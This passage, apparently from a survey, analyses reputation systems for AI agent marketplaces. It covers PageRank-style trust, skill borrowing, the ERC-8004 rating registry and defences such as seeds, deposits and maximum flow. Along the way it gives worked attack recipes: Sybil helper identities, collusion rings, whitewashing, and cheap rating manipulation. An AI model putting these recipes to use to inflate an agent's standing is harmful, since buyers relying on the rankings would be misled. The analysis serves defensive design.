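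*TrustFlow* sets α to 0.85, which is just low enough for the proof to guarantee convergence. At 0.9 the iteration might still converge, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Even at 0.85, each step is guaranteed to shrink the error by only about 2 per cent instead of 15, so cutting it to a ten-thousandth could take about 490 steps instead of 57. In the paper's tests, the scalar gate needed 12 steps.

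The proof has a smaller gap that is easier to fix. It assumes that the weights arriving at each agent sum to at most 1, but *TrustFlow* scales the weights each agent gives out, so a popular agent can receive much more. Adding up the distances over all agents, instead of checking each one separately, fixes this.

### Tests on 50 synthetic agents

The tests used 50 made-up agents in eight fields, including medicine, law and finance. Ten queries each returned five agents, for a total of 50 places. Precision was the share of those places that went to agents in the right field, so each place was worth 2 percentage points.

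The scalar gate achieved the best result, 98 per cent, or 49 places, on a network of 156 interactions. This figure includes agents whose secondary field matches the query. Excluding those agents lowers it to 88 per cent. On a sparse network of 70 interactions, projection reached 78 per cent with those agents included and 68 per cent without them.

No version of f was best in every case. In another test, *TrustFlow* added 612 interactions with hidden content to the sparse network and estimated the subject of each interaction by averaging the two agents' profiles. Strict precision rose from 68 to 78 per cent with projection but fell from 74 to 62 per cent with the scalar gate.

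A third version, squared gating, multiplies each number in the sender's reputation by the square of the corresponding number in e. These 384 squares sum to 1, so they average 1/384 and almost no reputation passes along the arrows. Squared gating had a strict precision of 72 per cent on all three networks. This suggests that profiles and other starting information can fill about 36 of the 50 places correctly without any trust from other agents. Passing on more reputation filled eight more places correctly in the best case and five fewer in the worst.

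The measure also doesn't account for how good an agent is. A terrible medical agent counts as a correct answer to a medical query, so the tests show how well *TrustFlow* finds agents in the right field but not whether it finds good ones.

This matters even more for the attack tests, in which precision never fell by more than 4 points, or two places. When five finance agents endorsed one another in a loop, precision rose from 78 to 80 per cent. Precision for a finance query would have been perfect even if all five had taken the top places. The 4-point loss came when two medical agents exchanged 40 endorsements and made many calls to other medical agents. *TrustFlow* also reports that malicious agents stayed in the bottom 30 per cent of the ranking, which is better evidence of resistance, though the test was very small.

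### When a program checks the result

Xia and Wang argue that when a program can check an agent's work, a ranking doesn't need recursion, in which each agent's score depends on the scores of the agents that rate it. A ranking based on opinions has to assess the agents giving them, because an opinion is only as reliable as its source. But a record that an agent passed a test has the same value even if an agent with a terrible reputation forwards it. The ranking then depends on test results for each agent and skill, which are scarce and can't be inferred from another agent's standing.

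The simulations in *Internet 3.0* support this, since a plain success rate was better at finding good agents than the paper's recursive method when all the reported outcomes were true. Xia and Wang recognise that an agent forwarding results could still withhold some. Someone also has to run the tests honestly, so the user has to trust whoever keeps the log instead of the reporting agents.

A test may also check very little. Chishti and colleagues rate a security scan as weaker evidence than an expert's attempt to break the software, and they warn that agents can learn to pass standard tests without being competent. Many kinds of work have no adequate test. Xia and Wang exclude translation, writing and summarising for this reason, and say that recursive methods become relevant again where ratings are the only evidence.

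### Borrowing from related skills

For work that a program can check, Xia and Wang estimate agent i's ability at skill k as

the sum of W(k,m) n(i,m) o(i,m) over all skills m / the sum of W(k,m) n(i,m) over all skills m

Here n(i,m) is the number of tasks the agent has done in skill m, and o(i,m) is its average result on those tasks. W(k,m) is how much a task in skill m counts as evidence about skill k. It is 1 if k and m are the same skill, β if they are related and 0 if they are unrelated.

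Suppose an agent completed one of two tasks in Splitwise, an app for sharing bills, and 18 of 20 Venmo payments. With β = 0.1, the 20 payments count as two tasks, and the Splitwise estimate is (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2) = 0.70. Without borrowing from the Venmo results, it would be 0.50. If every skill counted fully towards every other, the agent would have a single score of 19/22, or 0.86.

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills to find out when borrowing between skills helps. They measured routing regret, which is how much less able the chosen agent is than the best one available, averaged over the skills. Borrowing worked best when the agents differed greatly, the skills were related and each agent had done few tasks in each skill. When each agent had done one task per skill, borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. When each had done many, its direct record was enough. Borrowing between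 unrelated skills made the choices worse.

The AppWorld gain of 0.041 reflects the value of separate scores, not of borrowing, because it compares the best agent for each app with the best agent overall using only direct results. Each agent had 24 tasks per app, so there was little need to borrow. AppWorld agents also differed only about a third as much as those in the simulation that produced the large improvement. The evidence for borrowing therefore comes from simulations rather than real agents.

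Before adopting separate scores, a platform can run Xia and Wang's Conditional Information Value Test on its existing logs. The result is green if choosing by skill gains at least 0.03, choosing by individual task gains at least 0.05, and no single agent is best at everything. The result is green for the standard AppWorld set but not for the harder one. Xia and Wang note that these thresholds are not tests of statistical significance, and with small records the gains could reach them by chance.

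### One cheap success

Borrowing also lets an agent carry a reputation from an easy skill to one it lacks. In Xia and Wang's attack, an agent has a perfect record with a note-taking app and has never attempted a phone task. If it has done B note-taking tasks, its estimated phone ability is

(β × B × 1)/(β × B) = 1

The borrowing strength and the number of tasks cancel, so one successful note gives the same estimate as a thousand. Reducing β doesn't help unless it is reduced to zero. (Xia and Wang report that the attack works from β = 0.05 upwards, but by their formula any smaller positive value would do.)

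The router then sends every phone task to an agent that can't do any of them, and regret rises from 0 to 0.94. This figure must be for phone tasks alone, because the attacker is perfect at note-taking. Even if the attacker failed at the other six skills, the average regret over all seven would be at most 6/7, or 0.86.

Signed records don't protect against this attack, because the attacker's note-taking record can be genuine. An honest newcomer with one successful note and no phone tasks would also get an estimate of 1.

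The attack can also distort the test for separate scores. With only honest records, the measured gain from choosing by skill is 0.19 for the phone tasks. It falls to −0.06 if the attacker's record is included when choosing the best overall agent. The attacker's overall average is 1 because it has avoided every task it would fail, while the best honest phone agent appears to score 0.94. A platform that relied on this result would abandon separate scores and might then choose the attacker for every task.

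### Refusing to borrow without direct evidence

One of the four defences Xia and Wang tried borrows evidence only between skills whose results are correlated across agents. It works well in honest networks where some skills are unrelated, but the correlation between note-taking and phone results is 0.86, so the attacker can still borrow evidence between them. Capping the borrowed evidence didn't help either. A detector that looked for agents with a perfect record in the easy skill and none in the target skill found every attacker without false alarms, but the platform still had to act on its warnings.

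Only the zero-evidence gate stopped the attack. It prevents an agent from borrowing evidence for a skill it has never attempted, so the attacker had no phone estimate. Regret returned to zero, and the honest agents kept their scores.

The gate requires only an attempt, so the attacker can pass it by failing one phone task, then collect enough successful notes to outweigh the failure. With β = 0.1, Xia and Wang found that 64 notes were enough, giving an estimate of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two failures, 64 notes gave only 0.76 and the attack didn't work. But the attacker has no reason to fail twice, and doing 64 easy tasks may be worthwhile if phone work pays well.

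The gate also blocks honest newcomers. An agent that excels at related tasks but has never had a phone task gets no credit for its record, even though evidence from other tasks would be most useful in this case. The platform would have to give it a trial task first.

Another remedy would be to start every agent with a modest assumed record, as AgentRank-UC does with its constants a and b. With one assumed success and one assumed failure in the target skill, and β = 0.1, one successful note would give an agent a phone estimate of (1 + 0.1)/(2 + 0.1), or 0.52. The estimate would again depend on the number of tasks, and newcomers could still benefit from related work. Xia and Wang did not test this, and it would slow a patient attacker but not stop one, since the attacker's estimate would still reach 0.77 after 24 successful notes.

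## Fake identities and collusion

Instead of completing 24 easy tasks, an attacker can register extra agents, called Sybil identities, and have them vouch for the agent it wants to promote. On an open network, a new agent may need only a new cryptographic key, and a trust matrix doesn't show which agents belong to the same operator.

Suppose the three-agent network uses PageRank with α = 0.85 and an even restart, and an attacker adds seven agents: a target and six helpers. The target splits its trust equally among the helpers, and each helper gives all its trust to the target. No arrows connect the seven to A, B and C. With ten agents in the network, each gets 0.15/10 = 0.015 from the restart. If t is the target's score and h is each helper's,

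t = 0.015 + 0.85 × 6h

h = 0.015 + 0.85 × t/6

Substituting the second equation into the first gives t = 0.0915 + 0.7225t, so t = 0.330.

| Agent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.116 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.119 |
| Target | – | 0.330 |
| Each helper | – | 0.062 |

The target now scores nearly three times as much as C, the best honest agent, even though no honest agent has endorsed it or its helpers. Their trust came from the restart, which gives new and established identities the same amount. Because no arrows enter or leave the group of seven, it keeps its share, 70 per cent of all trust. The helpers then pass most of theirs to the target.

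Two helpers would have been enough to overtake C. With k helpers, the target scores (1 + 0.85k)/1.85 times the network's average. Two helpers give it 1.46 times the average, while C stays at 1.19 times however many fakes join. This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, so if the top agent in a marketplace scores 1,000 times the average, an attacker needs 2,176 helpers to overtake it, whether the marketplace has ten thousand agents or ten million.

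### Why a better formula won't fix it

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that every symmetric ranking rule has this weakness. Traupman describes symmetric rules as those whose scores don't change when someone relabels the agents. This is the isomorphism condition from the PageRank axioms, and PageRank with an even restart meets it.

In the theorem, an attacker can split itself into several identities, draw any arrows among them and divide the trust it receives between them. It can't increase that trust or change the arrows between other agents. A rule is rank-sybilproof if no attacker can use such a split to make one of its identities tie with or outrank an agent that used to rank above the attacker. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof, except a trivial one that ranks all agents equally.

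The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose a symmetric rule ranks B below C. B creates three fake agents, A′, B′ and C′, and links them with the same arrows as the originals. The arrows don't distinguish the copy from the original, so the rule must give C′ the same score as C. B controls C′, so it now has an identity that scores as high as C. The argument relies only on symmetry, so it applies to any symmetric formula.

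Copying a large network would take many fake identities, but according to the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), the theorem still holds if an attacker can add only one. Under PageRank, for example, if B stops trusting C and exchanges full endorsements with a single fake identity, B rises from last place to first with a score of 0.416. The fake identity scores 0.391, A 0.109 and C 0.084.

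The proof fails if the ranking starts from a chosen agent. Suppose A computes the ranking for its own use and counts only trust that reaches others along arrows from itself. A′ looks like A, but the ranking doesn't start from it, so no trust reaches C′. Some rules of this type are rank-sybilproof, and Loiseau gives PathRank as an example. But under a rule based on the maximum flow of trust, fake identities can still improve the attacker's rank, even though they can't raise its score. EigenTrust's seeds also break the symmetry, so the theorem no longer rules out protection, but this alone doesn't guarantee it.

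### Collusion and fresh starts

Colluding agents are real agents with separate operators, so a check for fake identities would not detect them. The greenbeards that voted for a secret word are an example. Suppose A and B agree to give all their trust to each other, while C still trusts A. With α = 0.85, A then scores 0.486, B 0.464 and C 0.050, so C falls from first to last.

Colluders are harder to recruit than fake identities are to create, because each colluder has its own interests and may want payment. But colluders may already have endorsements from honest agents, and two of them can make these count for more by endorsing only each other. Any trust that one of them receives from outside the pair then raises its score by 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, times that amount.

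An agent with a bad record can also abandon its name and re-register as a newcomer, which requires no false endorsements. This tactic, often called whitewashing, gains the agent nothing under PageRank or EigenTrust, because neither method records distrust and an agent that nobody trusts already has a newcomer's score. It does help the agent under methods that count failures. The simplest case of AgentRank-UC adds one assumed success and one assumed failure to each agent's record, so an agent with 10 successes and 30 failures has an estimated success rate of 26 per cent, and a new name would raise it to 50 per cent. A platform that starts recording failures to expose bad agents therefore also gives them a reason to change names.

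Loiseau uses a simple game to show what could stop agents from cheating. In each round, two honest partners gain 1 each, but an agent that cheats an honest partner gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When everyone can see who has cheated and refuses to cooperate with cheats, an agent does at least as well by staying honest, provided it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This fails if a cheat can gain 2, change its name and gain 2 again.

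Loiseau notes that an entry fee can restore honesty. An agent that cheats gains an extra 1 now but pays the fee in the next round. If it values the next round at 90 per cent of this one, the fee must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This is slightly more than the profit from an honest deal, and honest newcomers have to pay it too.

The other option is to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarises an analysis by Friedman and Paul Resnick, who found that this is inefficient but unavoidable unless participants have free names that they cannot replace. Meeting this condition for AI agents would mean giving each operator a permanent name in each marketplace.

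### The ERC-8004 registry

A public registry for AI agents can fill with placeholders when names are easy to get and replace. ERC-8004 launched in late January 2026, and Xiong and colleagues collected its records on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May. By then it had 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a working address for a service.

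One part of the registry gives each agent a numbered identity. Another stores feedback records, each with a number, two optional tags describing what the number measures, and a mark if the reviewer has withdrawn the feedback. The reviewer can also link to a file with details such as proof of payment. A third part, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on these blockchains.

The registry's summary function returns a plain average of the ratings from whichever reviewers and tags the user selects, rather than ranking agents recursively. According to the ERC-8004 specification, averaging everyone's ratings invites fake reviewers. The specification leaves the scoring of reviewers to outside services. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist, and tested whether the ratings could serve as a trust signal without them.

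| Test | Requirement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Commensurability | All ratings measure the same thing on the same scale | Stars, percentages, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenues share one field |
| Robustness | A few hostile ratings can't move the score at will | One rating can set an average to any value |
| Groundedness | Each rating reflects a real interaction | At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain cite neither a payment nor a task |
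| Economic soundness | Manipulation costs more than it can earn | The median cost is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base |

Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. On Ethereum, the ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5, because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 are revenue figures. An agent with one rating of 5 out of 5 and one entry for $1,600 of revenue would average 802.5.

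A single rating can move an average so far because the registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative, up to 10³⁸. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, an attacker can change the mean to τ by submitting

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that, but the attacker could still submit several ratings of 100. Raising the mean to τ would take

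n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

of them, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90. Few agents have that many ratings. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent needed five or fewer. The median cost of the attack is therefore the fee for one rating.

Xiong and colleagues found that the median Base agent whose payments they could identify had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain from a better score, but one average x402 payment, about 32 cents, would cover that cost more than a hundred times.

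Reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof. To test this, Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone digital dollars by the method x402 uses. About 94 per cent had not, and these reviewers wrote 95 per cent of the ratings.

### Reviewers with the same source of funds

The only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, and an owner can get round this by using a new wallet. But a new wallet needs coins to pay fees, and the blockchain records who sent the first ones. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They ignored funding by smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain).

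| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

Across the three blockchains, removing the flagged ratings would leave 82 per cent of rated agents with no feedback.

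Shared funding suggests that reviewers are fake but doesn't prove it, because, as with the x402 payments, an exchange or platform may have funded the wallets of many unrelated customers. The test can also miss fake reviewers if an operator funds each wallet from a different exchange.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence in some cases. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet submitted ten ratings of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. At the median fee, the 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16. Because a contract supplied the money, the shared-funding test would not have linked these wallets.

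Other flagged activity doesn't look like promotion. Twenty BSC reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that blockchain's total, and 73 per cent of these were exactly 70. Among BSC agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings lowered the average by a median of 9.1 points, whereas on Ethereum they raised it by 11.0. A program may be filling in the BSC ratings, which would make them no more useful to a buyer than fraudulent ones.

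### Would weighting the reviewers have helped?

Recursive scoring would probably not have fixed these ratings. The registry collects feedback on agents, but most of its reviewers are wallet addresses. If nobody rates the reviewers, they get trust only from the restart, and an even restart would give them equal weight no matter how many ratings each had written.

The flagged reviewers' share of the total weight would then equal their share of the reviewers. On BSC it would fall from 96 to 59 per cent, because a few reviewers wrote most of the ratings. On Base it would fall only from 93 to 91 per cent. On Ethereum it would rise from 41 to 74 per cent, because the flagged reviewers there wrote fewer ratings each than the other reviewers.

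If the reviewers also registered as agents and rated one another, the attack with a target and helpers would work. Overtaking an agent with 1,000 times the average score would take 2,176 helpers and 4,352 ratings, two per helper, because the target and each helper must endorse each other. The ratings would cost about $12 at Base's median fee, plus the fees for registering the helpers.

Placing the restart only on reviewers known to be honest would shut out most of the fakes. It would also leave most agents without a score, because they have no other feedback and recursion, though it can discount bad evidence, can't supply missing evidence.

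Simpler changes would remove the cheapest attacks. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, a limit on each reviewer's contribution, and a median or trimmed mean instead of a plain average. The limit would matter on Base, where one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. To control a median, an attacker needs about as many ratings as the honest reviewers have written. But the average rated agent on Base has only 4.3 ratings, so matching them would cost little more than a cent.

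### Deposits

These attacks are easy because new identities are easy to create. Even the protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) has this problem. It limits the damage each malicious user can do, but an attacker with a hundred identities counts as a hundred users. Prost makes a similar point about rate limits. Allowing each identity ten ratings a day has little effect on an operator that can create a thousand identities.

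One defence against fake identities is to require a deposit for each identity. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, propose a blockchain system on which agents would call and pay for one another's services. Any agent with a cryptographic key and the minimum deposit could join, so an attacker would have to lock up a deposit for each fake partner. Ruan and Zhang don't set the amount, but they say it must exceed what an attacker could gain in reputation from fake interactions. They argue for this defence but don't test it.

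It may be hard to set a deposit that deters attackers without driving away honest agents. Suppose the platform takes $100 for each identity and eventually returns it, and the money could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year. Over 100 days, about the length of the ERC-8004 study, the attacker with seven identities would lose $9.59 in interest. Each honest agent would lose $1.37, about twice what the median paid agent on Base received in that time. An attacker seeking a single large contract would accept the cost more readily than a small translation agent.

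Confiscating the deposits of fake identities would make the attack much more expensive. If the platform caught half of them, the attacker would expect to lose $350. But the platform would need better evidence than shared funding. Otherwise, honest agents that bought their first coins from the same exchange would lose $100 each.

Confiscation also has a theoretical limit, at least in restaking networks, where blockchain operators pledge deposits to several services. An operator with many identities can keep some out of an attack, or attack with several at once. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) proves that no confiscation rule prevents both. The theorem doesn't cover agent marketplaces, but an attacker there could also protect part of its money by keeping some identities out of the fraud.

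Older proposals make identities harder to obtain in other ways. Traupman mentions requiring new users to spend computing time or pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. A CAPTCHA is no use in a marketplace for AI agents, because the honest applicants are programs too.

### Checking who runs each agent

A platform that knows which agents share an operator can treat them as one. In the ten-agent example, merging the attacker's seven identities leaves a network of four agents. If the platform also ignores self-trust and treats an agent with no other partners as trusting everyone equally, the attacker's combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.048, and it ranks last.

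The check has to apply to operators, because one company may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents. Someone also has to carry it out. Prost cites a result by John Douceur that a network can't prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

Whether such an authority exists depends on where the agents work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. A company that runs all the agents already knows who controls them. Several organisations that share an environment under agreed rules could require every member to identify itself. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so there may be nobody to require a check or enforce its result.

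For ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by shared funding or verified identity and capping each group's influence. This would make it harder to gain influence by creating new wallets, but if groups were based on funding, unrelated people who funded their wallets from the same exchange would share one cap. They also suggest extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet funded from the same source as the owner's.

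An identity check can stop an operator from re-registering only if it ties the operator to its past record. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and the registry files ratings under the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good record along with the name. An agent can also start again on another blockchain. Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, scores on the two blockchains had almost no correlation (0.05). An agent's reputation on one was therefore a poor predictor of its reputation on the other, though part of the mismatch may be noise because the ratings are of poor quality.

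### Counting different partners

Identity checks can't stop real companies from trading endorsements. AGNT2's second defence therefore weights an agent's number of interactions by how many different partners it has had. Two colluding agents that deal only with each other have one partner each, however many jobs they invent. Ruan and Zhang say that once an agent has no new partners, further fake interactions produce "at most log-linear growth" in its score. They apparently mean that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of interactions. In that case, going from 100 fake jobs to 10,000 would only double their contribution.

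The rule is much weaker against fake identities, because each one counts as a separate partner. If the seven fakes in the example all traded with one another, each would have six partners, while no agent in the original three-agent network could have more than two. Counting partners therefore works only if the deposit or an identity check already limits the number of fakes. The rule also penalises honest specialists, such as the insurance checker with two clients a year.

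AGNT2's third defence is to detect unnatural trading patterns. In ordinary markets, a few partners usually account for most of an agent's business. The system would flag agents whose trade is spread evenly across their partners, or whose partners fall into two distinct groups by volume, and freeze their reputations until someone reviews them. An honest translator that has done one job for each of forty clients could therefore have its reputation frozen. An attacker can avoid being flagged by making its fakes trade in realistic proportions. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that colluders can schedule interactions to look legitimate, and describe their defences as economic and statistical deterrence, which an attacker with enough money could overcome.

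Combining several kinds of evidence makes an agent's score harder to fake if the score is the lowest of the individual signals rather than their average. An attacker then has to improve its weakest signal, so extra endorsements won't help an agent with no proof of payment. Prost tested this approach in simulations of scientific publishing. Networks of fake identities and collusion rings lost rank once they went beyond a small scale, but the approach also made the ranks of honest accounts match the quality of their work less closely.

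## Rankings anchored in agents the user already trusts

Deposits, identity checks and partner counts are meant to keep false identities out of a network or make them hard to create. A ranking can instead admit false identities but give them no trust until an agent outside their group endorses them. To do this, the designer places the restart distribution on seeds, which are agents trusted in advance, rather than spreading it over all agents.

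In the attack on the three-agent network, a target and six helpers got 70 per cent of all trust without a single honest endorsement, because the even restart gave each of them a share. If A is the only seed and α is still 0.85, the seven get no restart trust. They also have no endorsements from outside the group, so their combined score G must satisfy G = 0.85G, which means G is zero. A scores 0.45, B 0.19 and C 0.36, the same as they would without the attack, however many helpers the attacker adds.

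When each user picks the seeds, the method is called personalised PageRank, and different users may see different rankings. EigenTrust does the same calculation with one set of pre-trusted peers for the whole network. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers until these made up 70 per cent of the network. When peers used EigenTrust to choose whom to download from, about 10 per cent of downloads were bad, mostly because honest peers sometimes shared faulty files by mistake.

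### TrustRank

The best-known test of seeds on real data comes from web search. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used seeds to separate reputable websites from spam among 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. Their method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, although bad pages often link to good ones. Trust that starts at good sites should therefore mostly stay among them.

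The researchers looked for seeds from which trust would spread widely. They found candidates by running PageRank with all the links reversed, so that a site scored highly if it led to many others. Some spammers also ranked near the top, because they had copied the entire Open Directory with all its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory, and checked the first 1,250 by hand. They accepted only 178 as seeds, because each had to be free of spam and have an identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company, in control of its contents.

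To compare TrustRank with ordinary PageRank, the researchers sorted the sites by each score, divided each ranking into 20 groups and checked a sample by hand. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. In PageRank's second group, which held the sites ranked 87th to 751st on the entire web, almost 20 per cent of the usable sample was spam. One of the researchers classified both the seeds and the sample, so the test doesn't show whether other people would have classified the sites the same way.

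The method fails where good sites link to bad ones. A spammer can post a link on a reputable message board, or attract links by hosting something useful, such as copies of software manuals. Gyöngyi and colleagues give an example with seven web pages, in which a bad page scores 0.13 because a good page links to it. Two good pages score lower, one at 0.12 and the other, which has no incoming links, at zero.

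### How a closed group multiplies trust

An honest agent hiring a fraud, or a fraud working honestly long enough to earn some trust, is the equivalent of a good page linking to a bad one. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust performs well against three kinds of malicious coalition but poorly when two different kinds of malicious peer work together. In one such scheme, which Kamvar and colleagues also describe, some peers supply only genuine files and pass the trust they earn to others that supply only fakes.

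Suppose C plays the first role. It moves 10 per cent of its trust from A to a closed group, and A is still the only seed. The group's total is

G = 0.85(G + 0.1 × C's score)

so

G = (0.85/0.15) × 0.1 × C's score

C's score is now 0.296, and a tenth of that is directed to the group. The group ends up with 5.67 × 0.0296 = 0.168, or 16.8 per cent of all trust, which is more than the 16.0 per cent held by B, whom A hires directly. The multiplier 5.67 is α/(1 − α). Trust that enters the group keeps circulating inside it and loses only 15 per cent at each step, so each unit counts 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + … = 5.67 times. Without damping, trust would never leave the group, and the group would end up with all of it.

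Extra identities can't increase the 16.8 per cent, but the attacker decides how to divide it among them. An identity that endorses itself can keep all of it and overtake B. If the platform deletes self-endorsements, a target with one companion gets 9.1 per cent.

A lower α reduces the multiplier. At an α of 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5 and the group's share falls to 3.9 per cent. But trust also reaches fewer honest agents, because the part of the total that has passed along three or more arrows falls from 61 to 22 per cent.

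Another remedy is to stop counting repeat visits. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a method called personalised hitting time, which scores an agent by the probability that a crawler starting at the seed reaches it at least once before stopping. If the crawler continues with probability 0.85 at each step, B scores 0.63 and the first member of C's closed group scores 0.17. Nothing the group does internally can raise the 0.17, because it only affects where the crawler goes after reaching that first member. The attacker can still link its identities in a chain. The second would score 0.14, the third 0.12 and so on, so one endorsement from C gives every fake in the chain a positive score.

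### Maximum flow

Both methods divide an agent's trust into shares, so 10 per cent of C's trust counts the same whether C has risked one cent or a thousand dollars on the group. Maximum flow uses amounts instead of shares. Each arrow has a capacity, the most trust that can pass along it, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it through the network from the user's own agent.

Suppose A would risk $50 on B and $50 on C, B would risk $80 on C, and C would risk $10 on an attacker's target. The flow from A to C is $100, half of it directly and half through B. The flow from A to the target is only $10, because all of it has to pass through the $10 link from C. Even if the attacker creates a thousand helpers and sets the capacities among them to $1 million, the flow from A to the target is still $10.

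A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the start to the destination. All flow has to cross every cut, so it cannot exceed the capacity of any of them. The maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, by a standard theorem. For the target, the smallest cut is the single arrow from C. For C, it is A's two outgoing arrows, which add up to $100. According to Prost, the reputation system Advogato used flow from a seed in this way to limit how many malicious identities a community could accept.

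The limit applies to each identity separately, so an attacker can place several identities side by side and each gets the full score, as Nasrulin and colleagues point out. Ten fakes behind C would each score $10. The user would see the same attacker ten times in the ranking and could lose $10 to each fake.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that prevents this by using up the capacity. A payment goes through only if the routes from payer to recipient have enough capacity, and the system then reserves the amount on every arrow of those routes. If the payer is satisfied, the system releases the reserved capacity and increases the capacity of the payer's own arrow to the recipient by the amount paid. If the payer complains, the reserved capacity is permanently lost. This limits the honest agents' combined exposure to the capacity of the arrows that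 lead from them into the attacker's group. Their exposure stayed within that limit in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities.

An attacker can still raise the limit by behaving well first. After $100 of good work for satisfied clients, it has $100 of new capacity to cheat with. The protection also depends on complaints. If a payer says nothing before the deadline, the system treats the silence as neutral and frees the capacity for the attacker to reuse. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest clients respond in time, but on eBay dissatisfied traders were the most likely to stay silent.

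A malicious buyer can pay honest agents and then complain about their good work, destroying capacity that others need. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of routes. If a route can have at most four arrows, each dollar the buyer pays can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents. Processing a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a large contract but far too much for a one-cent data request.

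Nasrulin and colleagues compared walks and flows on 153 weeks of posts, likes and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation behind a digital currency. Each week they linked a seed to the ten most reputable members and let one of the ten create fake accounts. Stopping the walk sooner limited the attacker's gains, and both walk-based methods limited them more than maximum flow did.

They also tried lowering the score of any member whom the seed could reach only through one intermediary. This protected the ranking better than shorter walks and distorted honest members' scores less, although it would penalise a newcomer whose only client so far is C. Discounting old feedback, the usual remedy for outdated scores, made the ranking more vulnerable because it gave new feedback more weight and the attacker could create new identities every week.

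### Anduin

AgentValve needs everyone to pay through a new system. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle Research (2026) asked whether the payments agents already make could support a ranking anchored in each buyer's own history. They collected 66.1 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin uses a graph that links each buyer to the providers it has paid. To rate a provider that a buyer has never used, Anduin looks for three-step routes: from the buyer to a provider it already pays, from there to another customer of that provider, and on to the new provider. The middle step runs against the direction of payment, so the route shows that someone with similar purchases has also paid the new provider, not that the known provider has endorsed that customer.

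In one of the paper's examples, a buyer has paid a known provider $4. Two of that provider's other customers have also paid a new provider. One has paid $8 to each provider, and the other has paid $1 to each. The three rules give the new provider different scores.

| Rule | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | The maximum flow from the buyer to the new provider | $4 |
| Sum | A separate flow through each shared customer, added up | $4 + $1 = $5 |
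| Amplified flow | The maximum flow after multiplying the buyer's payment by the number of shared customers who paid the new provider | $8 |

Under the flow rule, a second shared customer adds nothing because the buyer's own $4 is the limit. The other two rules count each additional customer as more evidence. The amplified rule doubles the buyer's $4 to $8 and lets the bigger customer use all $8.

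Two proofs show that the score an attacker can gain is limited by what it pays to providers the buyer already knows. Suppose the attacker creates a new provider and any number of false customers, who pay m dollars in total to these known providers. No honest customer has paid the new provider, so every route to it passes through a false customer. The edges between the known providers and the false customers therefore form a cut with total capacity m, and the flow score can't exceed m. Under the sum rule, each false customer contributes at most what it paid to known providers, so the score again can't exceed m. The amplified rule enlarges only the edges that leave the real buyer, which aren't part of this cut, so the same limit applies. Payments among the attacker's own accounts cost only fees, but they don't raise the limit.

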